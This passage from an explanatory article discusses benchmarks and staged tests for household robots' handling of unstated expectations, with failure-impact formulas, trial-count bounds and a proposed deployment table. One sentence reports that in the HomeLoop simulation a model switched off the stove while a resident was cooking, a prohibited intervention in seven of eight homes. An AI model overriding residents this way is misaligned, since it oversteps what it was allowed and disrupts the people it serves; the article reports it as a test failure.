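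Training on examples helped a lot, but only in familiar scenes. A version of π0.5 trained this way scored 82% for honouring stated preferences, but 28% when the objects were in a new layout. Li and colleagues also replaced some preferences with hints, such as telling the robot that the mug had just come out of the microwave instead of asking it to use the handle. The same version scored 43% on these hints, and another that had also trained on ordinary tasks scored 70%. Someone at home might not mention the microwave, so a real robot would have to notice where the mug had been.

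The third benchmark is about damage. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, built a simulator called FailBench that can cut a robot's power, lock a joint, distort a sensor or weaken the grip partway through a task. They estimate the impact of a failure as

$$\text{impact} = \sum P \times S,$$

where $P$ is the chance that the robot or its load hits a particular object if it fails, and $S$ is how serious that would be.

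The experiment published so far covers only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried an object along each of four routes 60 times, with a 25% chance of dropping it on each trip. The researchers set the severity of a drop at 10 for red objects and 2 for white ones.

| Route | Effort of moving | Predicted damage | Damage in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
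| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

A robot that adds effort and predicted damage picks route 2, because its total is 1.710, slightly lower than route 3's 1.722. But in the simulation, route 2 did 14 times as much damage as route 3. Each route had only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky ones may explain much of that difference. The robot would have picked route 3 if it had given damage 1.2 times as much weight. The experiment compared routes, not robots, so it doesn't show which systems fail most gracefully.

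### Who wrote the hidden requirements

Researchers wrote or chose the requirements in all three benchmarks, sometimes with help from a language model. None came from a study of real homes. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their requirements reflect their own perspectives and may not fit users of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds. In FailBench, an owner's expectations would be represented by the severity values, but those were preset by colour.

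Li and colleagues asked 15 people how plausible the study's preferences were in a household, and the average rating was 8.35 out of 10. Such ratings can identify strange preferences, but they can't show which preferences are missing. The researchers also excluded any preference that software couldn't score automatically. That rules out preferences like that of the woman who felt that a robot disturbed the mood of her painting room.

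The main weakness of using a benchmark to test for unstated expectations is that it can include only requirements its designers have thought of. If none of them pictures somebody asleep on the floor, a robot could get a perfect score and still catch that person's hair. Home studies don't depend on foresight in the same way. Researchers could see that households had unplugged the charger without having predicted it.

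### Turning an accident into a test

Engineers can add an expectation to the tests once a home study or an accident has revealed it, as with the fake pet waste, but this is only a partial answer. The case of the woman in South Korea whose robot vacuum sucked in her hair shows what turning an expectation into a test involves.

Users expect the robot to stop when its brush catches something attached to a person. To test this, engineers could lay a dummy head on the floor, with real hair fixed to a force gauge, and send the robot past. The robot passes a trial if the brush stops within one second, the pull never exceeds five newtons (about the weight of half a litre of water), and the brush stays off until somebody restarts it. A robot that fails any trial fails the test. These thresholds are illustrative, and a real test would need medical advice on the force limit.

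By itself, this criterion would reward a robot that stops at every rug fringe, so a companion test should require the robot to clean a fringed rug without help in, say, 19 out of 20 runs. Testers should also replace the hair with other things that can get caught, and keep some of these variants secret so that developers can't train for them.

Passing a few trials proves little about a rare accident. If a robot passes all $n$ trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

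$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a robot completes 60 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. Getting that bound below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible with an automatic rig but not in people's homes. Simulated cases also take little work to create. Li and colleagues estimate that adding a preference to about five tasks takes 20 minutes of human work.

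Even so, these tests are written after the accidents happen. A robot that can climb stairs or open cupboards will cause problems that no vacuum ever did, so its makers will still have to put it in homes to find out what to test.

### Results in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence (2025), which develops AI models for robots, describes the biggest challenge in robotics as doing even simple tasks in new settings and with new objects. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two of the company's founders, reports that π0.5 succeeds 50% to 80% of the time on tasks such as cleaning a kitchen in an unfamiliar home. Earlier methods almost never succeeded. The company was aiming for 98% to 99% before selling to consumers.

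A robot that does five tasks a day fails, on average, once a day at an 80% success rate, once every ten days at 98% and once every 20 days at 99%. Even a completed task may leave the user unhappy. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, π0.5 finished nearly every movement and handling task but mostly ignored the preferences. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported the first signs that a newer model could combine its skills to do unfamiliar tasks, such as using new kitchen appliances.

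Simulations confirm that good results in one setting don't automatically carry over to another. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, the model that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded 25.2% of the time on those and 80.2% on tasks it had trained on. In *HomeLoop*, the model Gemma passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one other home. It also switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included this task, though it had made no prohibited interventions in the main house.

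### A staged test for a new home robot

A maker can combine these methods in stages, starting where mistakes have minor consequences and moving to the next stage only when the robot does well enough. The stages and thresholds below are suggestions, not an established procedure.

| Stage | What to measure | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation in hundreds of varied homes | Items damaged, hard limits broken, results in the worst home | The robot breaks a hard limit in any home |
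| At least ten furnished homes new to the developers, without residents | Interventions per run, items damaged | The robot endangers a tester, or needs help in more than one run in five |
| Two-week stays with residents and a supervisor | Preparation minutes, rooms closed to the robot, expectations missing from the tests | A near miss with a person or pet, or preparation that takes longer than the robot saves |
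| At least six months with residents and no supervisor | All of the above, and use at six months | An injury, repeated damage of the same kind, or more than a third of households giving up |

When engineers test a robot in simulated homes, its performance in the worst home matters more than its average across all of them, because each family lives in only one home. Engineers should also run the tests built from past accidents in simulation, and repeat them after every software update.

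In the furnished homes, testers should leave everything where they find it. If they pick up the socks first, they are doing the preparation work themselves, and the robot's results will look better than they should. Ten homes are too few to show that a robot is reliable. Even if it works in all ten, it could still fail in a quarter of similar homes, by the formula above.

The supervised stays are meant to find expectations that the tests don't cover. Before the robot arrives, the researchers should record what residents expect and photograph the rooms, as the vacuum studies suggest. Each time somebody steps in or complains, the researchers check whether an existing test covers the problem. If five homes in a row reveal nothing new, the set of tests is probably good enough to proceed. If every home adds several tests, it is too early to leave families alone with the robot.

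The supervisor has to leave eventually, because residents may behave differently with an expert in the house, and the robot may get help that nobody records. During the unsupervised months, researchers need to interpret the measures together. Suppose a household rescues its robot once every four runs in the second week and once every 20 runs in the sixth month. If the family now spends five minutes clearing the floor instead of one, and has closed two of its five rooms to the robot, those changes may explain most of the fivefold improvement.

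The researchers should also define "use" before they start. Vaussard and colleagues write that six of the nine Swiss households stopped using the robot, whereas Fink and colleagues, describing the same homes, count two that stopped and four that used it occasionally. Under the rule in the table, the robot would fail by the first count and pass by the second. The researchers could count a household as using the robot if it runs the robot at least once a week during the final month without a reminder from them. If the robot does seasonal work, such as mowing a lawn, the final month would have to fall within the season.
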